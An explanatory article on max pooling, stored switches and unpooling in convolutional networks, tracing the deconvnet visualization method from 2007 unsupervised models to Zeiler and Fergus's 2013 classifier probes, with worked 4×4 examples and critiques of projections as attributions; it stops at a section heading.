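# Unpooling and the inversion of max pooling in convolutional networks: tracing high-level activations back to low-level features

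## Max pooling, switches and unpooling

Max pooling, an operation in the convolutional neural networks that most computer vision relied on in the 2010s, divides a grid of numbers into small windows and keeps only the largest number in each. Unpooling uses a record of where those numbers came from to put them back in place, and fills the rest of the grid with zeros. Researchers have used unpooling to trace a single number deep inside a network back to the part of the picture behind it, hoping to see what the network detects at that point. Whether the resulting picture shows this depends largely on what max pooling discards and how much the record of positions preserves.

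### The network

A convolutional classifier passes an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, through a stack of layers and returns a probability for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "keyboard". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual layer as a convolution with learned filters, followed by a function that sets negative values to zero and, in some layers, by max pooling. The network in that paper also rescales the values for contrast at some layers, and its last few layers connect every input to every output.

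A filter is a small grid of weights, such as 3×3. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each patch it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums, arranged in the order of the patches, form a feature map. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large sums where the image goes from bright to dark. Each layer has many filters and produces one feature map per filter (96 in the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network), and each filter in the next layer spans all of these maps. Each position in a feature map is a unit, and its value for a given image is the unit's activation. The ReLU function, max(x, 0), sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

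Max pooling then shrinks each feature map separately. In the simplest arrangement, the windows are 2×2 and do not overlap, which halves the map's height and width. The distance from one window to the next is the stride, here 2. For a map of width i and windows of width k with stride s, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the output width as ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down.

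Because every layer looks at patches of the layer below, a unit high in the stack depends on a sizeable patch of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the size with a rule that works downwards from the chosen unit:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the relevant region in layer l, and $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the window width and stride of that layer. For example, a network might apply a 3×3 convolution, 2×2 pooling with stride 2 and another 3×3 convolution, with stride 1 in both convolutions. One unit at the top then depends on a region 3 positions wide in the pooled map, 6 in the map before pooling and 8 in the image. Without the pooling layer, the region in the image would be 5 pixels wide. Any procedure that goes back down through the same connections can only reach pixels inside this region,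 so the architecture provides some localisation whatever the filters have learned.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) list three possible reasons to use pooling. It may make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input, it lets higher layers cover more of the image, and it treats each feature map separately, which could make training easier. They suspected that only the wider coverage mattered, and tested this by replacing pooling layers with convolutions of stride 2. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, their best network without pooling misclassified 9.08% of the test images, against 9.31% for a network of about the same size that kept max pooling. So a good classifier can do without max pooling, and a network without it has no positions of maxima to record.

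### A 4×4 example

Here is a feature map X after the ReLU, with the four values that max pooling returns from its 2×2 windows:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&0\\0&3&0&1\\0&0&4&0\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left window holds 1, 0, 0 and 3, and its maximum is the 3 in row 2, column 2. The other maxima sit at (1,3), (4,1) and (3,3), counting rows first. These four positions are the switches, one for each window. Unpooling takes the pooled values and the switches and builds

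$$\hat X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&0\\0&3&0&0\\0&0&4&0\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Two non-zero values have gone, the 1 at (1,1) and the 1 at (2,4). The other ten zeros happen to be right, but only because X was mostly zeros to begin with. Compare a second map:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&2&0\\0&3&0&0\\1&1&4&3\\2&1&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Y has the same maxima as X in the same places, so it gives the same pooled map, switches and unpooled map, even though pooling discarded half of its total (11 out of 22). Nothing computed from the pooled values and switches alone can distinguish X from Y. In all, 110,592 different maps with non-negative whole-number entries and no ties for the maximum give this same result.

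Groenendijk, Dorst and Gevers (2022) point out in *MorphPool* that max pooling cannot be fully inverted, but that no discarded value can exceed the maximum of its window. For a non-negative map, each original value therefore lies between its value in the unpooled map, where the missing entries are zeros, and its value in a map that repeats each maximum across its whole window. Zero is the lower end of that range, and it is convenient because it adds nothing to the sums when a filter is applied afterwards.

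The documentation for *MaxUnpool2d*, the unpooling routine in the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, describes the operation as a "partial inverse". It also notes a smaller ambiguity about the size of the input. A 4×5 map pools to the same 2×2 size as a 4×4 map because the fifth column falls outside every window, so a user who wants the original shape back has to supply it.

### Pooling as a selection matrix

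Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, put the operation into matrix form. Write X row by row as a single column x of 16 numbers. The four maxima are then entries 6, 3, 13 and 11, taking the windows in reading order. With the switches fixed, pooling multiplies x by a matrix P that has one row per window and a single 1 in each row, at the position of the maximum:

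$$P=\left(\begin{array}{cccc|cccc|cccc|cccc}0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\end{array}\right)$$

The product p = Px is (3, 2, 2, 4), the pooled map. Unpooling multiplies p by the transpose of P, the same table with rows and columns swapped, which returns each of the four numbers to its own position among the sixteen. Both steps are linear while the switches are fixed. Max pooling is non-linear because the switches change from one image to the next. *MatConvNet* (2014), the manual of a MATLAB toolbox for convolutional networks, writes the matrix as S(x) to show that it depends on the input.

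Two short identities follow. Since the windows do not overlap, no two rows of P have their 1 in the same column, and so

$$PP^{\top}=I,\qquad P^{\top}P=D,$$

where I is the 4×4 identity matrix and D is a 16×16 diagonal matrix with ones at positions 3, 6, 11 and 13 and zeros everywhere else. The left-hand identity means that pooling after unpooling returns the pooled map exactly. The right-hand one means that unpooling after pooling returns Dx, the original map with everything except the maxima wiped out. (Overlapping windows spoil this, because one position can then win in two windows.) It also follows that of all the maps that P sends to p, the unpooled map has the smallest sum of squares: 33 in the example, against 35 for X and 54 for Y. Unpooling picks the least map consistent with the record, which is a reasonable default but carries no evidence that the lower layer looked like that.

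The left-hand identity assumes that the second pooling reuses the old switches. A real pooling layer finds the maximum again, and the identity then requires the map to be non-negative. A user's post on the PyTorch forum, *About the MaxUnpool partial inverse property*, gives a counterexample. A window with −1 and −1 in its top row and −2 and −3 below pools to −1. Unpooling puts the −1 back among three zeros, and pooling again returns 0. The classifiers here apply a ReLU before pooling, so no negative entries arise and the identity holds. It also holds under the pooling rule that Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, uses for an earlier, unsupervised model. That rule selects the entry of largest magnitude whatever its sign, so in one of the thesis's examples it selects −0.86 over 0.45, and it never selects a filled-in zero over a non-zero value.

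Ties cause a different problem. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) observes that equal values within a window are common in image work, since flat surfaces produce regions of uniform intensity, and that the pooling routine must then choose among them. After a ReLU, the obvious case is a window of zeros. Its switch depends on a software convention and carries no information about the image. This is harmless if unpooling only puts a zero back, but a procedure that works down from a higher layer may well send a non-zero signal to that window, and the switch then places the signal at an arbitrary position.

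The matrix form also shows how pooling differs from the convolutions around it. Dumoulin and Visin write the convolution of a 4×4 map with a 3×3 filter as a matrix C, which has the same 4×16 shape as P. Each row of C holds the nine filter weights, in positions that are the same for every image. Multiplying by the transpose of C maps 4 numbers back to 16. This operation is called transposed convolution or, rather misleadingly, deconvolution. It restores the input's shape and the pattern of connections but generally not the values, because $CC^{\top}$ is not the identity. Zeiler and colleagues used the deconvnet for unsupervised learning in 2011, and in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus adapted it to trace an activation in a trained classifier back to the pixels. Their version alternates unpooling and transposed filtering, with a ReLU between them.

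### How much a switch holds

A 2×2 window has four positions, so a switch takes one of four values and needs 2 bits. The four switches in the example therefore need 8 bits and have 256 possible arrangements. Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla (2015), in *SegNet*, used switches to save memory. Their network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pavement and so on, which requires the sharp boundaries that pooling blurs. Storing the feature maps from before each pooling step would preserve those boundaries but take a lot of memory. They stored only the switches, which in principle take 2 bits per window, and reported that this slightly reduced accuracy.

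Each switch holds only a few bits, but a network has many switches. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier pools its first layer in 3×3 windows, so each switch has nine possible values and holds at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The pooled layer has 96 maps of 55×55 values, which makes 290,400 switches that hold at most about 920,000 bits. The input, a colour image of 224×224 pixels at 8 bits per colour, takes about 1.2 million bits, so the switches of this one layer could in principle hold about three quarters as much information as the image. The true figure must be lower, because the windows overlap and neighbouring switches are far from independent. The last pooled layer, with 256 maps of 6×6 values, has only 9,216 switches, which hold at most about 29,000 bits.

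This count matters when interpreting an image made by unpooling through several layers. The procedure may start from a single activation, but it also uses a large amount of stored information about the particular input image. A recognisable dog in the result could come much more from that information than from the chosen unit.

### Three things "inverting" can mean

People who speak of inverting max pooling may be after the answer to any of three questions:

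- Where in its window was the maximum?
- What did the lower feature map look like?
- How much did each lower feature matter to the unit above?

Except in ties, the switches identify where each maximum was, but they provide little information about the rest of the lower map, as X and Y show. Networks usually fill the gaps by other means. SegNet uses trained filters to make the sparse unpooled maps dense, and *U-NetMN and SegNetMN* (2025) still describes the same scheme for segmenting radar images. Groenendijk and colleagues fill the gaps with nearby maxima instead of zeros. In a test on depth images of building interiors, with 2×2 pooling and no extra filters, this raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.352 to 0.385. Such methods produce a plausible or useful lower map but cannot recover the original.

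Measuring how much a feature mattered requires the weights of the unit above, which neither the switches nor the pooled values contain. Suppose this unit multiplies the pooled values 3, 2, 2 and 4 by the weights 0, 3, 1 and −1 and adds the results, giving 0 + 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. The largest entry in the unpooled map, the 4 at (3,3), lowers the unit's output, and the next largest, the 3 at (2,2), has no effect on it. The unpooled map is therefore a very misleading picture of what excites the unit. Sending the four products down to the switch positions gives a better map, with 6 at (1,3), 2 at (4,1) and −4 at (3,3), which changes if the weights change.

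However, removing the feature at (1,3) would not lower the unit's output by 6. Setting that entry of X to zero makes the 1 at (2,4) the maximum of its window, and the unit falls from 4 to 1. In Y, the rest of the window is empty, so the same change lowers the sum to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The pooled values, switches and weights are the same for X and Y before the change, so no method that uses only these can distinguish the two outcomes. The discarded values therefore affect a feature's importance as well as the look of the lower map, at least if importance means the effect of removing the feature.

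A method can therefore do well on one of these questions and fail on another. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues from a simplified mathematical model that a deconvnet with max pooling does "nothing but image recovery", and that the recovery is imperfect. If so, its output shows what was in the picture but almost nothing about why the network chose a class. Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test with the opposite strengths, in which they covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. This measures how much a region matters to the classifier's output, but doesn't show what any feature map held there.

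## 2007 to 2012: pooling locations in unsupervised feature learning

Switches first appeared in models that learn features from unlabelled images. Training adjusts a model's filters until it can rebuild each image from a compact description, in the hope that the filters will also help with recognising objects. Rebuilding a sharp image requires the positions of its features, but a description that includes them changes whenever the object moves, which makes recognition harder. Storing the positions separately, as switches, avoids this conflict.

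### What and where

*Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition* (Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, 2007) divides the description of an image into a "what" and a "where". The encoder convolves the image with a set of filters and takes the maximum of each feature map. The maxima form the "what" vector, and their positions are the "where". The decoder uses both to unpool the maxima, then applies a second set of filters and adds up the results.

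They first tried this on artificial images of 17×17 pixels, each containing two crossing bars. Each bar had one of four orientations and one of 25 positions. The encoder had four 7×7 filters and pooled over the whole of each 11×11 feature map, so the "what" vector had four numbers. After training on a few thousand images, each filter detected one orientation, and the four numbers stayed the same wherever the bars were. An ordinary autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a few units and then reconstructs it) with four hidden units did not learn bar detectors. But it also lacked convolution, so the comparison does not show how much the stored positions contributed.

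For each training image Y, the procedure first runs the encoder to get a provisional vector and the positions U. It then keeps U fixed and searches for the vector Z that minimises

$$\lVert Y-\mathrm{Dec}(Z,U)\rVert^2+\lVert Z-\mathrm{Enc}(Y)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps Z close to what the encoder can compute. One small adjustment to the decoder's filters then reduces the first term, and one to the encoder's filters reduces the second. After training, a single pass through the encoder is enough to approximate Z.

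The positions helped to train the filters, but for recognition Ranzato and colleagues discarded them along with the decoder and passed only the maxima to a classifier. With 300 labelled handwritten digits from MNIST, the error was 7.18%, against 10.63% for a network trained with labels throughout. With all 60,000 labels, the errors were nearly equal (0.64% and 0.62%). On Caltech-101, which contains photographs of 101 kinds of object, the method's accuracy was 54% with 30 labelled images per category, against 20% for a nearly identical network trained only with labels.

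### Images as sums of filters

The first deconvolutional network had no pooling. *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) described an image as a sum of feature maps, each convolved with a learned filter. A convolutional classifier computes its feature maps from the image, but here the procedure has to find maps that, once convolved, add up to the image. This is deconvolution in the proper sense, like recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one, and the paper borrowed its methods from image deblurring.

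Many sets of maps give the same image because there are several times as many unknowns as pixel values. The cost function therefore adds a penalty on the total size of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, an approach known as sparse coding. There is no encoder, so every new image requires its own search. With three layers, the search took more than a minute for a 150×150 image.

Zeiler and colleagues built a second layer by treating the first layer's maps as the image and repeating the procedure. The second-layer filters represented corners, curves and T-junctions. Features from the two layers gave 66.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, slightly above the 64.6% that the same type of classifier reached with SIFT, a standard hand-designed description of local edges. But the features did not develop into representations of object parts. Zeiler later attributed this to missing components in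 the model, and the next version added pooling.

### The adaptive deconvolutional network

A technical report from December 2010, *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* by Zeiler and Fergus, introduced max pooling with switches, and Zeiler and colleagues published the developed model in 2011. For layer l and image y, the cost is

$$C_l(y)=\frac{\lambda_l}{2}\lVert \hat y_l-y\rVert^2+\sum_k \lvert z_{k,l}\rvert_1 ,$$

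where $z_{k,l}$ is the k-th feature map of the layer, the second term adds up the absolute values of all entries, and $\lambda_l$ sets how much accuracy counts against sparsity. The reconstruction $\hat y_l$ is an image, whatever the layer. For layer 3 it is

$$\hat y_3=F_1P_1^{\top}F_2P_2^{\top}F_3\,z_3=R_3z_3 .$$

From right to left, $F_3$ applies the third layer's filters, $P_2^{\top}$ unpools with the second layer's switches, and so on down to the pixels, with no ReLU between steps. With the switches fixed, $R_3$ is a single matrix, and its transpose maps pixel errors back up to layer 3 by filtering and pooling.

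The pooling regions extend across neighbouring feature maps as well as over space. Each covers 3×3 positions in three adjacent maps in the first layer, and in two adjacent maps in higher layers. A switch therefore has three coordinates, the third of which identifies the map that the selected value came from. In the earlier example, where −0.86 is selected over 0.45, the two values belong to different maps. The switch records which of the two filters produced the selected value, so it holds part of the "what" as well as the "where".

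To find the feature maps of a layer, the procedure keeps the filters and the lower layers' switches fixed and repeats four steps:

1. Rebuild the image from the current maps and subtract the original.
2. Send this error up to the layer with the transpose of $R_l$, and change the maps a little in the direction that reduces it.
3. Move every entry towards zero by a small fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross. With an amount of 0.1, for example, 0.45 becomes 0.35 and −0.05 becomes 0.
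4. Pool the maps, which gives new switches, and unpool them again at once.

Processing a new image takes ten rounds per layer, or 1.25 seconds for all four layers. During training, each pass through the images runs one round per image and then adjusts the filters to reduce the remaining error.

Step 4 matters for the inversion problem because it sets everything except the maxima to zero. A map like Y in the 4×4 example would become $\hat X$, and the next round would have to repair the damage to the image using only the remaining entries. When the search ends, each pooling region holds at most one non-zero value, so unpooling loses nothing. An ordinary classifier has no such step, and its feature maps can be as dense as Y.

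### Why each layer rebuilds the pixels

Most layered models of the time, including the 2007 and 2010 ones, trained each layer to reconstruct the output of the layer below. The third layer's target was therefore the second layer's output, including its omissions and errors, and the errors built up with each layer. Zeiler and colleagues trained every layer to reconstruct the pixels instead. The switches made this practical because they gave each layer a direct linear path down to the image, so the gradient was easy to compute however many layers lay between.

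In their 2010 report, Zeiler and Fergus call this choice "vital in practice", arguing that the constraint is otherwise too weak to produce good filters. They may well be right, but the recognition results cannot confirm it. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 66.9% with the 2010 model to 71.0% with the 2011 model, but the later model also had pooling, more layers, full connections between layers and different training images.

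### One activation, many pictures

The switches complicated recognition. Two images can have the same value in the same top-layer map and still look quite different, because each has its own switches. Zeiler and colleagues projected the activations of a single fourth-layer feature map for six images down to the pixels. The results showed parts of faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner.

This is less surprising given how much information the switches can record. For a 150×150 grey image, a projection from layer 4 passes through 27,570 switches, which could hold up to about 123,000 bits. The image takes 180,000 bits at 8 bits per pixel. In practice the switches must hold less than their maximum, because sparse maps leave many regions empty.

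The top-layer values were therefore not comparable between images, and Zeiler and colleagues did not give them to the classifier directly. They took the 50 largest activations in layer 4, projected each one separately down to the first layer's feature maps, and used these projections as the input. For one photograph of a woman, the second-largest activation gave the left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and the third gave mostly hair. The classifier, spatial pyramid matching, counts which kinds of local pattern occur in each cell of several grids laid over the image. It reached these accuracies:

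| Features | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 64.6% | 29.5% |
| Layer 1 | 67.8% | 31.2% |
| Layer 4, projected down | 69.8% | 30.1% |
| Layers 1 and 4 | 71.0% | 33.2% |

Caltech-256 is a harder collection with 256 categories. The margins of error are around one percentage point, so the combined features clearly beat SIFT on both collections. The results for layer 4 alone are less convincing, since it scored two points higher than layer 1 on one collection and about one point lower on the other.

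The 2011 paper also used projections to show what the filters had learned. For each feature map, it took the largest activation in the training set and projected it down with the switches of the image that produced it. The first layer gave edges, the second junctions and curves, and the fourth nearly complete objects. The layer 4 pictures are weaker evidence than they appear that a filter stands for a whole object, because they rely on the same switches that turned one feature map into both a face and a schooner.

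### Max or average unpooling

Other models of the period did not use switches. When unpooling, some put each value in the centre of its region and others spread it equally over all positions. Zeiler and colleagues compared these options in their own trained model. They reconstructed images from the 25 largest activations in layers 2, 3 and 4, changing only how the unpooling placed the values, and then tried to classify the reconstructed images.

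Using the recorded positions gave sharp images. Spreading values equally blurred the images, and placing them centrally made the parts jitter out of line. Both changes lowered recognition. Dropping the third coordinate, which identifies the map a value came from, was the most harmful change. It severely deformed the objects and lowered recognition much further.

This was the argument for max unpooling, and it is a good one if the aim is to copy the image faithfully. The test also shows how much of the copy comes from the switches, since the activations and filters were the same in every version.

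### A weight for every position

Max unpooling and equal spreading are two cases of a more general rule. Zeiler and Fergus (2012), in *Differentiable Pooling for Hierarchical Feature Learning*, gave each pooling window its own vector of weights w, one for each position i. If p is the pooled value and z(i) the value at position i, then

$$\text{unpooling: } z(i)=w(i)\,p,\qquad \text{pooling: } p=\sum_i w(i)\,z(i),\qquad \sum_i w(i)^2=1 .$$

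The last condition gives the vector unit length, so pooling after unpooling returns p. Max unpooling is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Equal spreading over a 2×2 window uses four weights of ½. A pooled value of 3 then becomes four entries of 1.5, and pooling multiplies each by ½ and adds the results to get 3.

With no further restriction, the weights could store the entire window. The top-left window of X holds 1, 0, 0 and 3. Setting p to √10 and the weights to these four numbers divided by √10 reproduces it exactly. Nothing would be lost, but the pooled value would no longer say anything about the pattern, and Zeiler and Fergus noted that such pooling "would not generalize at all". They therefore made the weights follow a bell curve over the window. Before rescaling to unit length,

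$$w(i)^2\propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\gamma_x}{2}(x_i-\mu_x)^2-\tfrac{\gamma_y}{2}(y_i-\mu_y)^2\right),$$

where $(\mu_x,\mu_y)$ is the centre of the curve and $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma_y$ set how narrow it is in each direction. A very narrow curve picks out one position, as max pooling does, and a very wide one treats all positions alike. The curve cannot reproduce the window with 1 and 3 on its diagonal, because in a 2×2 window the products of the weights on the two diagonals are always equal.

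Unlike a switch, the curve can shift by a fraction of a pixel. The search can then adjust the centres and widths in every layer to reduce the reconstruction error, whereas max pooling takes the largest value in each window. On MNIST, a two-layer model with these curves misclassified 0.84% of digits, against 1.25% with max pooling, and its reconstructions lacked the jagged edges that max unpooling produced. With one layer, however, max pooling did slightly better (1.30% against 1.38%), and it also did better when the features could be negative.

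Zeiler and Fergus also changed how they displayed a feature. They sampled at random from the activations that occurred in the data, because the largest activations show only the inputs that excite the feature most.

### From rebuilding images to probing a classifier

Zeiler gives practical reasons for abandoning this line of work. The models learned without labels and had trouble matching the best classifiers. Adding a classification term to the loss made training unstable, and searching for the features of millions of images took too much time and memory. Meanwhile, large convolutional classifiers had begun to perform very well. They use the same operations as deconvolutional networks but in the opposite direction, so it was easy to attach a deconvolutional network to a classifier and map its activations back to pixels. In their 2013 work on visualising classifiers, Zeiler and Fergus describe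 the attached network as "just a probe of an already trained convnet".

The operations are similar, but a good reconstruction means something different in a classifier than in the unsupervised models. The unsupervised models search for feature values that rebuild the image, and training fits their filters to the same goal, so a sharp reconstruction shows that the training worked. A classifier computes its activations in one forward pass, and training adjusts its filters only to predict the labels correctly. Its projections may still resemble the image, but the resemblance isn't evidence that the classifier relied on what they show.

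*Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, January 2013) describes classifiers trained with random pooling. The network picks one position in each pooling window with probability proportional to its activation, so in a window with activations 1, 0, 0 and 3, it picks the 3 with probability 3/4. This reduced overfitting and cut the test error on CIFAR-10 from 19.40% with max pooling to 15.13%.

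Zeiler and Fergus then projected the third-layer feature maps for a picture of a horse back to the pixels. With max pooling, the projection preserved many of the image's edges. With average pooling, which has no winning position to record, the result had no discernible structure. Random pooling gave pictures much like those from max pooling, with small distortions that varied with the positions drawn. When they drew the positions with equal probability instead, almost all of the horse disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers.

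The positions evidently matter a great deal to the picture, but their separate contribution is harder to judge. The network selects them during the forward pass, so selecting them differently probably changed the activations as well. The comparison also uses only one image of a horse, judged by eye. The projections start from a whole layer of feature maps, so they cannot show what any single unit responds to.

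## 2013: projecting a trained classifier's activations back to pixels

The first layer's filters act directly on pixels, so they can be displayed as small images. A fourth-layer filter in Zeiler and Fergus's classifier is a block of weights on 384 feature maps, and displaying it would be uninformative. Their method instead takes one activation from a real image and carries it down through the network's own filters, using the switches from that image.

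The classifier has five convolutional layers, with max pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5, followed by three fully connected layers. Training it on ImageNet 2012, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 12 days on a single graphics card.

### The procedure

For a given image and a chosen unit, the deconvnet works as follows:

1. Run the image through the classifier and store the switches at each pooling layer.
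2. Keep the activation of the chosen unit and set every other activation in its layer to zero.
3. If the layer has a pooling step, unpool with the stored switches.
4. Apply a ReLU.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which gives a pattern over the feature maps of the layer below. In practice, this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving with it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels, or stop at any layer on the way.

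Let $C_l$ be the convolution of layer l, $P_l$ its pooling with the switches fixed, and $R_l$ the signal that arrives from above. One round of steps 3 to 5 is then

$$R_{l-1}=C_l^{\top}\max\!\left(0,\;P_l^{\top}R_l\right).$$

Unlike the 2011 model, the projection involves no learning or search, and one forward pass supplies the switches for examining any unit.

The ReLU is also new. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the classifier's feature maps are never negative, so valid reconstructions of them shouldn't be either. They also tried keeping only the positions where the forward ReLU had let a value through, but in a footnote to the 2014 version of the paper they describe the resulting pictures as "significantly less clear". That is a reason to prefer applying the ReLU to the reconstruction for display, though clearer pictures aren't necessarily more faithful. In the same version, they note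 that the procedure resembles backpropagating from a single activation. The procedure also skips the contrast rescaling that the classifier applies on the way up, so the path down does not exactly mirror the path up.

A single activation spreads over a growing area as it is projected back to the image. The filter of a layer 5 unit, before that layer's pooling, covers 3×3 positions in each of the 384 maps of layer 4, so the first transposed filtering turns one value into 3,456. The signal then covers 5×5 positions in layer 3 and 7×7 in the pooled maps of layer 2, which unpooling widens to 15×15. In the image, it can cover 139×139 pixels out of 224×224, or about 39% of the area. The weights and switches determine what appears inside that square.

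### The 4×4 example, continued

Max pooling turned the 4×4 map X into the pooled map with rows (3, 2) and (2, 4). Suppose a unit in the next layer applies these weights to it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its activation is 3 − 2 + 1 + 2 = 4. To project it, the deconvnet keeps the 4 and multiplies it by each weight, which gives the pattern on the left. Unpooling moves the four values to their switch positions, and the ReLU then removes the −4:

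$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-4&0\\0&4&0&0\\0&0&2&0\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&4&0&0\\0&0&2&0\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, define a lower unit's contribution as its activation multiplied by the weight on it. Next to the projection, the contributions look like this:

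| Position in X | Pooled value | Weight | Contribution | Projected value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (1,3) | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (4,1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (3,3) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns disagree in every row except the bottom one, and there the match is an accident.

### Opposing features vanish

The feature at (1,3) lowered the unit's activation. Without it, max pooling would select the 1 at (2,4) instead, and the activation would rise from 4 to 5. The projection is blank at both positions, as it would be if that part of the map had no effect on the unit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes this as a general failing of deconvnets, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still calls the method unsuitable for features that count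 against a prediction.

The deconvnet can also miss features that raise the output. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, a and b, a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − a − b), and an output of 1 − h. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so the inputs caused the increase. But the output puts a weight of −1 on the hidden unit, so the signal arrives there as −1, the ReLU sets it to zero, and neither input receives anything. The inputs raised the output by reducing a hidden unit that lowers it, and the deconvnet blocks every path of this kind where the signal first turns negative. An image classifier may well have many such paths, for instance where evidence for a dog suppresses a unit that supports the cat class.

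### Projected values are not contributions

The projection is 2 at both (4,1) and (3,3), though one feature contributed twice as much as the other. A projected value is the chosen activation times a weight, so it does not include the lower unit's own activation.

Another image might have a pooled map with rows (5, 1) and (0, 0). The unit's activation is again 5 − 1 = 4, so its projection to the pooled map is also unchanged. The two lower features each receive a 2, although this image does not contain them. Their pooling windows contain only zeros, so the switches are arbitrary, and unpooling produces a picture that shows the two absent features at arbitrary positions.

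Zeiler and Fergus describe the procedure as reconstructing the activity in the layer beneath, with each structure weighted by how much it contributed to the activation. In the example, the output is closer to the pattern that matches the unit's positive weights, arranged according to the image's switches. It neither reconstructs the activity beneath nor weights structures by their contribution. The difference is probably smaller when the activation is among the strongest in a large collection of images, because a unit with many inputs rarely becomes very active unless the features with large positive weights are present. A typical activation does not guarantee that those features are present.

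A deconvnet therefore gets almost no image-specific information from a network without pooling, since only the size of the starting activation varies between images. Samek and colleagues showed this with a handwritten-digit classifier that had no pooling layers. When they slightly rotated an image of a 3, the deconvnet's picture did not rotate with it, but the picture from a method that also uses the lower activations did.

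Multiplying by the lower activations does not settle what the unit detected, however. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider a linear unit with two inputs, the simplest case there is. The quantity of interest, y, appears only in the first input, and a disturbance ε appears equally in both. The unit recovers y by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. With y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2 and the output is 0.5. Three reasonable descriptions of this event then come apart:

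- The part of the input that carries y is (0.5, 0).
- The contributions, weight times input, are (2.5, −2).
- The deconvnet's projection is (0.5, −0.5).

The projection gives the second input as much prominence as the first, even though the second contains nothing about y and its weight serves only to cancel the disturbance. Kindermans and colleagues argue that weights in general show how a unit extracts its signal and can look quite different from the signal itself. They tested this on the units of VGG16, a large image classifier, and found that directions learned from data captured the information in a unit's input better than its weights did, so the problem isn't confined to toy examples.

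### The nine strongest activations

For their main experiment, Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and found each map's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They projected each activation separately and printed the projections beside the corresponding image patches. Erhan and colleagues' 2009 method searched for the single input that activates a unit most strongly. Using nine real images also gives some idea of how much the input can vary while the unit stays active.

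The pictures show that layer 2 responds to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Some layer 4 maps are fairly specific, with one responding to dog faces and another to birds' legs. Layer 5 responds to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Parts that distinguish one class from another, like the eyes and noses of dogs, look exaggerated in the pictures compared with the original photographs.

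One layer-5 map is the best example of what a projection can add to a patch. Its nine patches appear to have little in common because their foreground objects differ. The projections omit most of the foreground and show the grass behind it, so Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the map responds to grass. Someone looking only at the patches would probably have focused on the objects and might have given up on interpreting the map.

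The hypothesis that the map responds to grass is a good one, and it would be easy to check by covering the grass, then the object, and seeing which change lowers the map's activation. The paper's occlusion tests concern other maps, so the only evidence for the claim is the projections and the presence of grass in all nine patches. A foreground object's absence from a projection also doesn't show that the object was irrelevant, because an object that lowered the activation would be missing too.

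The visualizations also show only each map's nine strongest activations. A layer-5 map has 13×13 positions before pooling, so it produces about 8.5 million values over the validation set, and the top nine are roughly one in a million. In 2012 the same two researchers had sampled activations at random to avoid this bias, but here they went back to the largest. Nine pictures of dogs that activate a map most strongly are little evidence of what a moderate activation of that map means, and most activations that contribute to a decision are moderate.

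Zeiler and Fergus also followed individual feature maps through training by projecting each map's strongest activation at eight points between the first and the 64th pass through the data. Maps in the lower layers settled within a few passes, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. Some projections changed abruptly when a different training image began to produce the strongest activation, so an abrupt change does not necessarily mean that the filter itself changed suddenly.

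### A fault in the 2012 network

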